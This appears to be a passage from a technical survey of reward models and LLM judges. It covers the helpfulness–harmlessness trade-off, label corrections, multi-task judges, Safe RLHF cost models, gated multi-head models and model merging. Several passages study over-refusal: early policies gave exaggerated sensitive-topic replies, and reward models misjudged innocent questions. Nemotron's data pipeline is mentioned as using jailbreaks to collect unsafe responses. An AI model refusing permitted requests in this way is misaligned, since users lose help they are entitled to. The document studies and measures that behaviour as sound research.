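In each family, the larger model either improved on both values or got worse on both. This is evidence that progress on one value need not come at the expense of the other.

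Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard for a reward model to be competitive on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They ranked the ten best models on each value and found a correlation of −0.57 between the rankings. Selecting only the best models can by itself produce a negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one value reaches the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Ranking all 19 models by their published accuracy on pairs gives a correlation of about +0.69. Models that do better on one value therefore tend to do better on the other, although the best model on one may not be the best on the other.

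The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison at large scale, but of policies rather than reward models. The AI company Reflection trained models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters on the same data with the same recipe. The larger model refused harmless requests 48.7% less often, while its pass rate on harmful requests was only 3.1% lower. In Reflection's tests, the released model still complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests, and it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful ones. These results are only indirect evidence about reward models, because a policy can also learn to distinguish harmless from harmful requests from other sources.

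Larger models probably avoid much of the loss that the small models show, provided the training data contain what the model needs to learn the distinction. To settle this, researchers could train the same three kinds of reward model from one modern family at 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compare them on requests that should and should not be refused.

### Labels and missing examples

A small number of labels can matter more than a large increase in size. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 186,000 responses from real conversations, judging each response by the user's next message. This method can mislabel a good response when a chatbot rightly refuses a request and the user complains. The researchers used a language model to find such complaints and correct about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the total.

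Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model with and without the corrections and tested both versions on *RM-Bench*. Without the corrections, the model was right on 28.5% of requests that should be refused and 97.0% of those that should be answered. With them, it was right on 90.4% and 72.0%, which raised the average from 62.8% to 81.2%. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model averages 70.7% at the same difficulty level. The researchers conclude that a reward model's safety boundary is very sensitive to its training data.

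In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipping labels at random had no significant effect on chat or safety accuracy until 40% of them were flipped. This seems to suggest the opposite, but random flips leave most labels correct, so they usually shrink score gaps without reversing them. Users who complain about refusals all skew the labels in the same direction, and on a topic that few other examples cover, they can determine what the model learns.

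Anthropic's harmlessness data probably contains few innocent questions that merely sound dangerous, because its crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies. A reward model can fit that data by associating alarming words with refusal, which would explain why even the mixed models got more than a third of XSTest's innocent questions wrong.

Developers can add training pairs that teach a reward model to judge from the request whether a refusal is appropriate. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes two kinds of safety pair. For harmful prompts, the rejected response is unsafe. The developers obtain these responses by using jailbreaks or by keeping outputs that a safety classifier flags. For safe prompts, the rejected response is an unnecessary refusal. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety but still mixed 10% helpfulness data into the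 safety model's training set.

A reward model also needs examples of responses to difficult requests that do more than comply or refuse. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. A bare refusal earned a high harmlessness score, so the policies learned it quickly while their helpfulness was still improving. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. Anthropic's harmlessness data had few examples of that skill.

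In counselling, a good response often has to be both helpful and safe. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) trained reward models on 10,000 preference pairs drawn from counselling data, from a second dataset or equally from both. The mixture had the best average accuracy across the counselling test set and *RewardBench*. That average favours a mixture, because each model trained on only one dataset is tested on at least one set unlike its training data. Adding counselling data to existing reward models also improved their safety scores on *RewardBench*. The paper attributes this to a learned preference for redirecting a user responsibly over simply complying. If so, better examples can resolve some apparent conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness by teaching a single standard consistent with both.

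Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is likely to remain. In Bai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers judging helpfulness alone preferred policies trained only for helpfulness to policies trained for both values. The researchers attributed this partly to the missing examples, but they also expected the tension to be real and thought that caution might always make a model somewhat less helpful.

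## Whether broadly trained judges do better on new tasks

Developers often need a model to judge work for which nobody has collected preferences. The argument for broad training is that training a judge on more tasks raises its accuracy on held-out tasks, even when its accuracy on some of the training tasks falls a little. If this is true, the small loss could be worth accepting.

A negative transfer gap can't test this claim, because a held-out task has no specialist. The comparison has to be between a broad judge and a narrow one with the same starting model, training method and number of examples:

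benefit of breadth on task *t* = broad judge's accuracy on *t* − narrow judge's accuracy on *t*

Suppose one judge trains on 100,000 comparisons of summaries and another on 10,000 comparisons from each of ten tasks. If the second is better at judging translations, which neither trained on, the variety of its training tasks is the likely reason. If the second had trained on 100,000 comparisons from each task, it might be better just because it had ten times the data.

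A judge's performance on a new task also depends on what is new about it. The task may involve new questions from a familiar dataset, a new format (such as picking the better of two images after learning to rate single images), a new topic or a new value. A judge that learned to reward correctness in mathematics can apply the same standard to chemistry, but that training doesn't teach it how cautious an answer about drug doses should be.

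### Why variety could help

Many tasks share criteria. An invented fact is a fault in a summary, a news article or an answer to a medical question, so a judge that learns to spot invented facts in one of these should get better at spotting them in the others. Mistakes can also carry over, as when harmful medical training changed the judgments that Puri and Prakash's reward models made about law and sport.

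Training on varied data can also stop a judge from relying on the quirks of one dataset. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of a dataset's pairs, so a judge that always picks the longer response is right 70% of the time. If developers add an equally large dataset in which the shorter response is better in 70% of pairs, picking the longer response is right only half the time overall, and the judge has to learn something else to beat chance.

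More data from a single source can have a similar effect. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as the preferences. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had more votes but 57% on pairs where the shorter one did. With more training, accuracy kept rising on the pairs where the shorter answer had more votes and stayed about the same on the others.

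Training a judge on many tasks also teaches it to use instructions. If every training example has the same instruction, the judge can ignore it without increasing its training loss. HelpSteer's annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a judge can't predict all five ratings unless it uses the instruction to tell which one to predict. An ordinary scalar reward model receives only a prompt and a response, so it doesn't get this training.

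### A judge trained on 102 tasks

The best-known early test of broad training is FLAMe, a family of judges that Vu, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *Foundational Autoraters* (July 2024). They collected 5.3 million human judgments from earlier research and organised them into 102 training tasks, from comparing chatbot replies to checking whether a source supports a summary. Each example contained a written instruction, the material to judge and the expected verdict. They trained Google's 24-billion-parameter PaLM-2 model on this mixture and tested it on 11 held-out benchmarks.

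| Held-out benchmark | PaLM-2 before training | FLAMe |
|---|---|---|
| Rating summaries (SummFeedback) | 13.3 | 48.0 |
| Checking claims against documents (LLM-AggreFact) | 54.8 | 81.1 |
| Continuing a text (ContrSearch) | 46.0 | 69.9 |
| Chat, reasoning and safety (*RewardBench*) | 62.9 | 86.0 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless replies (HHH) | 85.5 | 91.4 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 52.3 | 58.2 |
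| Literary translation (LitTrans) | 62.5 | 67.2 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQAEval) | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| Continuing a passage (RankGen) | 58.2 | 62.1 |
| Paraphrases (Dipper) | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Poems (CoPoet) | 54.2 | 53.6 |

Scores rose on nine of the 11 benchmarks, with a median gain of 5.9 points. Three versions of FLAMe between them also beat the leading proprietary models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on eight of 12 benchmarks. However, apart from *RewardBench*, the tests used at most 256 examples per task, so a gain of 4 points on a single-task benchmark could easily be due to chance.

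The starting model is also a weak baseline. PaLM-2 was right on only 45.2% of the reasoning pairs in *RewardBench*, which is worse than guessing, so part of FLAMe's gain may come from learning how to answer a judging question at all. Training on a single task might have taught it the same skill. Vu and colleagues did not compare FLAMe with a judge trained on the same number of examples from fewer tasks.

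Some of the held-out benchmarks resemble the training data. The training mixture included comparisons of summaries from the same source as SummFeedback, which tests ratings of single summaries. It also included Anthropic's harmlessness data, so harmlessness was not a new value on HHH. The benchmarks for poems and literary translations, which depend more on taste, come closer to testing a new standard. FLAMe lost 0.6 points on poems and gained 4.7 on literary translations.

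Vu and colleagues also tried changing the weight of each task in the training mixture. They trained copies of a partly trained FLAMe for 3,000 steps, each on a single task, and rated the effect on each category of *RewardBench* from +2 (clearly helpful) to −1 (harmful). They then gave helpful tasks much more weight and trained PaLM-2 again on the new mixture.

The reweighted judge reached 87.0% on *RewardBench*, compared with FLAMe's 86.0%, after training on about 40,000 examples instead of 960,000. Its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 77.0% in the hard chat section but fell by more than 2 points in each of the other three sections. Vu and colleagues had used *RewardBench* results to choose the weights, so it was no longer a held-out test. On the ten benchmarks that were still held out, the reweighted judge did better than FLAMe on three, worse on six and equally well on one. The new weights may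 not explain all of these losses, because the reweighted judge also had much less training.

They also found that, across versions of the model, performance on *RewardBench* correlated only weakly with performance on their other held-out tasks. If broad training mainly improved one general ability to judge, versions that did better on one benchmark would usually do better on the others.

### What narrow training achieves

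Narrow training can improve judgments on new tasks too. UnifiedReward, the image and video judge by Wang and colleagues, was trained on image understanding, image generation, video understanding and video generation together. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model on each domain alone and tested it on the other three. All 12 scores were higher than the starting model's, by 2.3 to 14.5 points. For example, training only on rating generated videos raised the score on video understanding from 48.2% to 62.7%. Beating an untrained model on a new task, as FLAMe did, is therefore weak evidence that training on many tasks helps.

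A unified judge trained on all four domains did better than specialists trained on one domain each, but this meant that no domain was held out for testing. To check whether longer training explained the difference, Wang and colleagues repeated each specialist's data until it had trained for as many steps as the unified judge. This raised the specialists' scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and the unified judge still led by 5.9 to 17.1. Its lead could still come from more data, because it trained on 236,000 different examples and each specialist trained on 50,000 to 69,000.

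In another experiment, Wang and colleagues came closer to holding the amount of data fixed by training joint judges on smaller mixtures. One mixture had 70,000 examples in total, about as many as the largest specialist was trained on. The next table compares the judge trained on that mixture with the specialists, assuming that both experiments were scored in the same way.

| Domain tested | Specialist's examples | Specialist's accuracy | Mixture's examples in this domain | Mixture's accuracy |
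|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 50,000 | 47.4% | 20,000 | 60.2% |
| Image generation | 68,700 | 64.0% | 20,000 | 64.9% |
| Video understanding | 51,000 | 74.2% | 20,000 | 74.3% |
| Video generation | 66,600 | 69.4% | 10,000 | 71.0% |

The mixture matched or beat every specialist despite training on far fewer examples from each domain. This is good evidence of positive transfer, especially for image understanding. Most of the full unified judge's gain in that domain came from questions about whether an answer describes things that are not in the image. It scored 78.4% on these questions, compared with 38.3% for the specialist. The gain on reasoning questions was much smaller, from 54.5% to 60.5%.

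The same experiments also show that accuracy in one domain can fall when the others get more training data. With 10,000 examples from each domain, accuracy on video generation was 71.5%. When Wang and colleagues raised the other three domains to 30,000 examples each, video-generation accuracy fell to 69.8%, while accuracy on the other domains rose by 2.9 to 3.9 points. Doubling the video-generation examples to 20,000 then raised its accuracy to 72.0%, with little change in the other domains.

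They conclude that larger domains can overwhelm a small one during joint training. Video generation's share of the mixture had fallen from 25% to 10%, which is enough to explain a small loss even if the domains don't conflict. But doubling the video examples restored some of that share and also added new information. Repeating the original 10,000 examples more often would separate the two effects. Even the joint judge's lowest score was slightly higher than the video-generation specialist's 69.4%.

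Better judgments also led to a somewhat better image generator. Wang and colleagues trained the generator SDXL on preference pairs chosen by either the unified judge or an image-generation specialist trained on a matched budget. On PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image, SDXL rose from 57.8 to 66.1 with the specialist and 68.3 with the unified judge, so the specialist achieved about four-fifths of the unified judge's gain. On HPSv2, another such measure, the unified judge's gain was more than double the specialist's.

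### Topics and sources

The range of topics in the training data seems to have made almost no difference in the *WorldPM* experiments. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and on the same number from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. They tested the models on five sets of preferences from outside the forums, covering subjects such as chat, code and safety. The averages in the last column weight the five sets equally.

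| Training source | Human preferences (PPE) | Correct answers (PPE) | *RMB* | *RewardBench* | *RM-Bench* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 |

If the mathematics sample was as large as the others, this is one of the best-controlled tests of topic breadth, because the starting model and method were also the same. Restricting the topic to mathematics lowered the average score by 0.1 points, while switching to a different forum lowered it by about 9. Quora and Reddit cover a wide range of subjects, so how their users vote probably matters more than what they discuss. Voters on the mathematics board may reward clear, correct and complete answers, which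 are good qualities on almost any subject. The result supports the idea that tasks share criteria, but also suggests that a judge can learn many of them from one good source.

Adding tasks that involve no judging seems to help even less. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes a general-purpose judge trained partly on ordinary instruction-following examples. Removing those examples reduced the model's general ability but had little effect on its judging.

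A judge can still get worse at tasks that its training mixture leaves out. *S2J* (2025) reports that training a judge only on tasks with objectively correct answers made it worse at subjective ones, and that a broader mixture improved its overall performance. Su and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in a judge trained jointly on mathematics, code and safety. Its accuracy on ordinary chat, which was not among its training domains, was 58.1%, down from the starting model's 59.4%.

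### Judges that learn one format

In March 2024, Huang, Qu and colleagues showed in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that a narrowly trained judge can do badly on a new format. They ran four public judges on each other's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. The last column gives the correlation with reference grades, and the two before it give accuracy.

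| Judge | Training format | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | Comparing | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | Comparing | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | Grading | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | Both | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | No special training as a judge | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

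Prometheus did worst when it had to compare answers. When the researchers had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, its accuracy rose to 54.2% and 45.3% on the first two tests. Much of its failure therefore came from the comparison format, although it still trailed the other judges.

Auto-J did best on unfamiliar tests and even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own. Training on two formats may have helped, but Auto-J was also larger than PandaLM and had different training data.

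Huang and colleagues argue that training on one task with a fixed template turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth the size of the judges, on each judge's training data. On JudgeLM's test, DeBERTa scored 81.3%, almost as high as JudgeLM, so the language model's ability to write and follow instructions had added very little there. On Auto-J's test, DeBERTa scored 31.7% against Auto-J's 53.6%, possibly because many of the examples were too long for it.

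Adding tasks should help if a single template causes the problem, but a recent experiment shows that it may not be enough. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges on six datasets about generated images, covering whether an image matches its description, whether it is safe, and whether it looks natural and well made. They trained one judge per dataset and one on all six. They started every judge from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and used supervised learning on the correct verdicts, then reinforcement learning.

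On the six training tasks, joint training raised the average score from 78.2 to 79.9 with supervised learning and lowered it from 79.9 to 79.7 with reinforcement learning. These are macro-F1 scores, which give the two possible verdicts equal weight. The supervised judge gained most, 3 to 4 points, on three sets of ratings that come from a single benchmark and probably describe the same images. It lost 1.6 points on image-text matching and 0.8 on safety. The reinforcement-learning judge lost 1.7 points on safety.

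Wu and colleagues then tested the joint judges on MJ-Bench, which required them to choose the better of two images. In training, the judges had seen one image at a time and answered yes or no.

| Judge | Matching image and text | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.41 | 73.07 |
| Joint supervised learning | 55.82 | 49.40 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 60.59 | 82.23 |

The supervised judge scored 89.5 on safety in the familiar format but did no better than guessing in the new one. Training on six tasks did not prevent this drop, probably because all six used the same format. Reinforcement learning avoided the drop and improved safety judgments by 9 points over the starting model, but improved matching by only 1.2.

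Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning that the reinforcement-learning judge wrote before each verdict. That is plausible, but they did not test any single-task judge on MJ-Bench, so the experiment doesn't show whether broad training contributed. A judge trained by reinforcement learning on safety alone might have done equally well. The test also covered only values that were in the training data, image-text matching and safety.

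### New questions and newer models

A judge may do worse on new questions even when the format and the standard stay the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick which of two answers was correct. They used difficult mathematics problems from DeepScaleR and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields, including law, business and philosophy. They compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to training questions with their accuracy on questions the judges had never seen.

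A judgment counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orderings of the two answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. The results below are for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with direct preference optimization on answers from newer language models.

| Dataset | Untrained, new questions | Trained, familiar questions | Trained, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
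| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 38.0% | 79.1% | 69.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 fields) | 36.3% | 59.2% | 55.8% |

Training helped a great deal on new questions, but less than on familiar ones. The improvement over the untrained model was about 77% as large on new questions as on familiar ones in mathematics, and 89% as large in the 14-field dataset. Breadth might explain the difference, but the mathematics judge trained on 70,000 examples and the other on 10,000, and the questions in the two datasets differ in more than breadth. Each judge trained on only one dataset, so the experiment did not test training one judge on both.

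Scores dropped further on answers from newer models. On new mathematics questions, a judge trained on older models' answers scored 68.6% on answers from the same generation and 65.4% on answers from stronger, newer models. Training on newer models' answers instead raised the score on newer answers to 69.7%. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern across their judges and datasets. So a broad judge will probably need training examples from newer models even if its tasks never change.

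### Benchmarks as tests of generalization

A benchmark is a poor test of generalization if its examples, or close copies of them, were in the training data. *OpenReward* (2025) found substantial overlap between *RewardBench* and the training data of two reasoning judges, JudgeLRM and RM-R1, so a high score on that benchmark could partly reflect memorization. Because *RewardBench* covers several domains, overlap can also make a judge that works well in only a few domains appear to work well in many.

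Results on several benchmarks give a better picture, because a reward model that leads on one can do poorly on others. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model led the public models on *RewardBench* with 94.1% but scored only 60.2% on *RMB*, where GPT-4o scored 73.8%. Its average across four benchmarks was the lowest of the nine public models. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a 70-billion-parameter Skywork judge, which did well on *RewardBench* and poorly on *JudgeBench*.

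These models differ in their data, size and method, so comparing them does not measure the effect of broad training. The comparisons do show that a high average on one multi-domain benchmark is weak evidence of general ability. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, most methods that add or improve training data help only with the kinds of change that developers anticipated when building the data.

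### New values

The hardest test of the claim is a value absent from training, but none of these experiments removes every example of one value and then tests for it. The closest evidence on harmlessness comes from *WorldPM*, which trained models on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. Forum votes mostly reward good answers and rarely concern whether a question should be answered at all. Wang and colleagues then trained the models further on three ordinary preference datasets and compared them with models that had no forum training.

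Across two model sizes and three datasets, the forum stage raised accuracy on *RM-Bench*'s code questions by an average of 3.7 points. On the harmlessness part of *RMB*, the average gain was 0.4 points, and two of the six models got worse. These models scored between 60% and 74% on harmlessness, so they had room to improve. They seem to have learned much more from forum votes about correct code than about harm. The later datasets may have contained safety examples, in which case harmlessness was not entirely new to every model.

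Using a larger preference dataset in the second stage did not help with harmlessness either. On *RMB*'s harmlessness pairs, models trained on a dataset of about 800,000 pairs that included safety data scored 9 to 10 points lower than models trained on only the helpfulness ratings from the 7,000-pair HelpSteer2.

Disagreement about what makes an answer good may also limit transfer. Training on more forum data made the models better at detecting deliberate flaws, and the largest model also improved on questions with a correct answer. The extra data did not improve agreement with subjective preferences at any size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict of standards, because their models came to favour long answers less while some of the tests rewarded length. Adjusting for length and formatting improved larger models' results, but adding training data still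 did not help.

Huang and colleagues tried to give their narrowly trained judges new standards by writing them into the prompt. Adding toxicity criteria hardly changed Auto-J's accuracy at spotting toxic messages, and they concluded that it had lost the ability to follow such instructions. But on a set of safety comparisons, naming safety in the prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it still responded to instructions to some extent, though its accuracy remained well below GPT-4's 98.8%.

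Liu and colleagues trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own principles for each question before scoring the answers. In a preliminary experiment on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, having the model write its own principles raised its accuracy on the hard chat section of *RewardBench* from 59.1% to 64.0%. Principles written by GPT-4o raised it to 68.0%, but that figure is probably too optimistic because the researchers had kept only those that led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. On a test of following precise instructions, the model's own principles did not help, and GPT-4o's selected principles added only 1.2 points.

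A written principle helps only if it states the right standard. For a question of correctness, a capable judge can often work out the standard from the question. But someone has to decide how much risk an answer about drug doses may carry and put that in the instruction. To test whether training on more tasks helps a judge apply such a standard, researchers could remove every harmlessness task from a collection like FLAMe's and train judges on 5, 20 and 80 of the remaining tasks, keeping the total number of examples the same. They could then give each judge a written standard for harmlessness and compare how well the judges apply it.

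## Designs between one shared model and many specialists

Several designs fall between one reward model with a single score and a full specialist for every domain. Some share part of the model, and others share the whole model but change how it is trained. The table lists these designs with the causes of negative transfer that each can remove.

| Design | What the domains share | What it can cure | What it leaves open |
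|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Nothing | Conflicting labels in training, limited capacity, poor optimization | How to combine the scores |
| Several heads and a gate | The body of the model | Conflicting labels, if each value has its own head | How to weight the heads |
| Merged weights | All parameters, after separate training | Poor optimization | Label conflict |
| Criterion in the prompt | All parameters | Unidentifiable domain | Which criterion to apply |
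| Distilled specialists | All parameters | Poor optimization | Label conflict |
| Weighted data | All parameters | Harmful or irrelevant training pairs | Accuracy outside the target domain |

### Separate models for separate values

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They were only partly specialized, because each also trained on some data from the other domain. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of pairs and the safety model on 56.2%. The gap was smaller on the safety test, where the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

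Meta used the safety score as the policy's reward if the prompt was tagged as a safety risk or the response's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses. Many unsafe answers to untagged prompts could therefore still earn a reward for helpfulness alone.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the values earlier, by having crowdworkers rank the same pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two labels for a pair could conflict, so the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmlessness labels.

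The cost model gives the more harmful answer the higher score. Its loss also includes a term that pushes each answer's score above zero if crowdworkers marked the answer harmful and below zero if they marked it harmless. This term gives the score a fixed zero point, which Bradley-Terry training alone does not provide.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of comparisons, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). Some of the noise in ordinary preference data may therefore come from annotators weighing the two values differently.

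The policy still needs one number, so Dai and colleagues combined the scores during policy training:

combined score = reward − λ · cost

The multiplier λ rises when the policy's average cost is above a chosen limit and falls when it is below. Suppose an answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5, the answer scores 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the refusal scores 0.5, so the answer is preferred. At λ = 2, the answer scores −1 and the refusal scores 2, so the refusal is preferred. This makes the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness explicit, and a developer can change it without retraining the reward model or the cost model.

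Three rounds of this training reduced a 7-billion-parameter policy's rate of harmful responses from 53.1% to 2.5%. The researchers also tried seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100, and the adjustable multiplier gave a better balance than any of them. In theory, a fixed multiplier equal to the final value of λ should favour the same policy, so the method's main advantage is probably that it finds a suitable value without trial and error.

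The limit applies to the average cost, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. A policy with a cost of −1 on 90 prompts and 5 on the other 10 averages −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or constrain the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off while the policy generates an answer, without changing the policy's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

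Giving each value its own model may not prevent interference within that value. Dai and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each round's data, and these models were right on 75.7% to 78.1% of test pairs from the same round. A reward model trained on a balanced mixture of all three rounds was right on 74.0% of pairs from a similar mixture, and accuracy dropped slightly more for the cost models. This is only weak evidence of interference, because the pooled models may have had less data from each round.

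### A shared body with several heads

A cheaper design than separate models puts several scalar heads on one language model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built such a model, called ArmoRM, in four steps:

1. Take the body of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that already knows pairwise preferences, and freeze it.
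2. Fit 19 linear heads to ratings from eight datasets, with one head for each objective, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity.
3. Subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score, chosen so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.
4. Train a small network, called a gate, to convert the prompt's internal vector into 19 weights that are never negative and sum to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

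Because the body is frozen, fitting one head doesn't affect the others, so the objectives cannot interfere at that stage. But a head can only use features the body already has.

A gate lets the request change how much each objective counts in scoring the response, which a fixed weighting cannot do. For example, the gate might give safety a weight of 0.2 for an innocent medical question and 0.8 for a dangerous request.

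| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Medical question | Refuses | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Dangerous request | Answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Dangerous request | Refuses | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

With equal weights, refusing the medical question wrongly scores higher than answering it. Lowering the safety weight to 0.3 for every prompt would fix that, but answering the dangerous request would then score higher than refusing it. No fixed set of weights ranks both pairs correctly.

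ArmoRM scored 89.0 on *RewardBench*, compared with 83.6 for the reward model whose backbone it uses. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat, from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 87.8% to 92.2% on safety, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. ArmoRM also had new training data and the verbosity correction, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate.

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten pooled sets of pairwise preferences. If those sets weight safety differently for the same kind of prompt, the gate will learn a compromise that depends on the mixture of sets, so label conflict can return at the gate. A gate also makes the model harder to inspect. According to *reward-lens*, no single direction in ArmoRM's internal vectors describes what the model rewards, because the weights change with the prompt.

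Other designs separate more of the network. *DMoERM* (2024) attributes poor generalization in reward models trained on several kinds of data to "multi-task disturbance." It classifies each input by task and sends it to a model for that task, which contains a separate LoRA module for each capability. *PrefMoE* (2026), which scores sequences of states and actions instead of text, gives several experts their own attention layers and blends their outputs with a gate. This is meant to avoid averaging labels from annotators who apply different criteria.

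### Learning from comparisons and ratings together

Joint training can also combine two kinds of label. Ratings of attributes such as correctness and coherence contain more detail than comparisons, but good ones are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one body with a head for each kind of label, using the sum of two losses:

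L = Bradley-Terry loss + Σₖ (predicted ratingₖ − actual ratingₖ)²

This model's body changes during training, unlike ArmoRM's. Training on the ratings helps it represent several aspects of quality, and the comparisons provide much more evidence about which responses are better overall. The two datasets need not share prompts or responses.

The next table gives average accuracy on *RewardBench*. The runs with 400,000 comparisons used 240,000 responses rated by GPT, and those with 40,000 comparisons used 20,000 responses rated by people.

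| Head tested | Starting model | Comparisons | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Gemma, 2 billion | 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| Comparison | Gemma, 2 billion | 40,000 | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Ratings | Gemma, 2 billion | 400,000 | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Ratings | Gemma, 2 billion | 40,000 | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Ratings | Mistral, 7 billion | 400,000 | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Ratings | Mistral, 7 billion | 40,000 | 66.0% | 79.9% |

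Both heads improved in every setting, which is good evidence of positive transfer. The rating heads generally gained more, as expected for the task with less data, but they lost 1.7 and 4.1 points on hard chat in the two settings with 400,000 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model, with a gate like ArmoRM's, narrowly beat a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 20,000 ratings, by 89.0 to 88.8. The smaller model had also trained on 40,000 comparisons.

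Sharing the body also worked better than combining separate models. When the researchers trained a comparison model and a rating model separately and averaged their scores, the averaged scores were worse for choosing the best of many answers than the comparison model's scores alone. The weaker rating model had made the average less accurate.

Their theory gives two reasons to expect mutual benefit. One theorem bounds the average predicted rating from below:

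average rating ≥ c · comparison score − ε

If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a comparison score of 4 guarantees an average rating of at least 1, and a score of 2 guarantees at least 0. The response that scored 2 could still have the higher rating, because these are only minimums. The other theorem states that, with enough data, joint training gives both heads lower errors than training each alone, because each set of labels provides information about the shared body.

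The assumptions limit how far this applies to conflicting values. The first theorem assumes that responses that win comparisons have higher ratings on the whole. This is reasonable for overall quality and correctness, but it would fail if the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and the ratings measured harmlessness on dangerous requests. The second theorem assumes that one set of body parameters is best for both tasks, which rules out a conflict over limited capacity.

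### Merging trained models

Merging avoids joint training. A developer trains models separately, usually from the same starting model, and then takes a weighted average of each parameter. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. *DogeRM* (2024) merged a Llama 2 reward model with language models specialised in mathematics and code. Merging both into the reward model together improved its judgments in those domains, even though the added models had learned to solve problems, not to judge answers.

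Averaging models' parameters can give a different result from averaging their scores. Suppose a model's score is the product of its two parameters. The pairs (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both score 2, but their average, (0, 0), scores 0. Such cancellation is less likely when the models are trained from the same starting model, but it can still happen.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) merged pairs of reward models trained with different random seeds and found that the effect depended on the training loss. Merging slightly improved ordinary reward models and clearly improved models trained by regression to predict a distribution of ratings, but it harmed models trained to do so by maximum likelihood. Merging can therefore reduce accuracy even when the models learned the same task.

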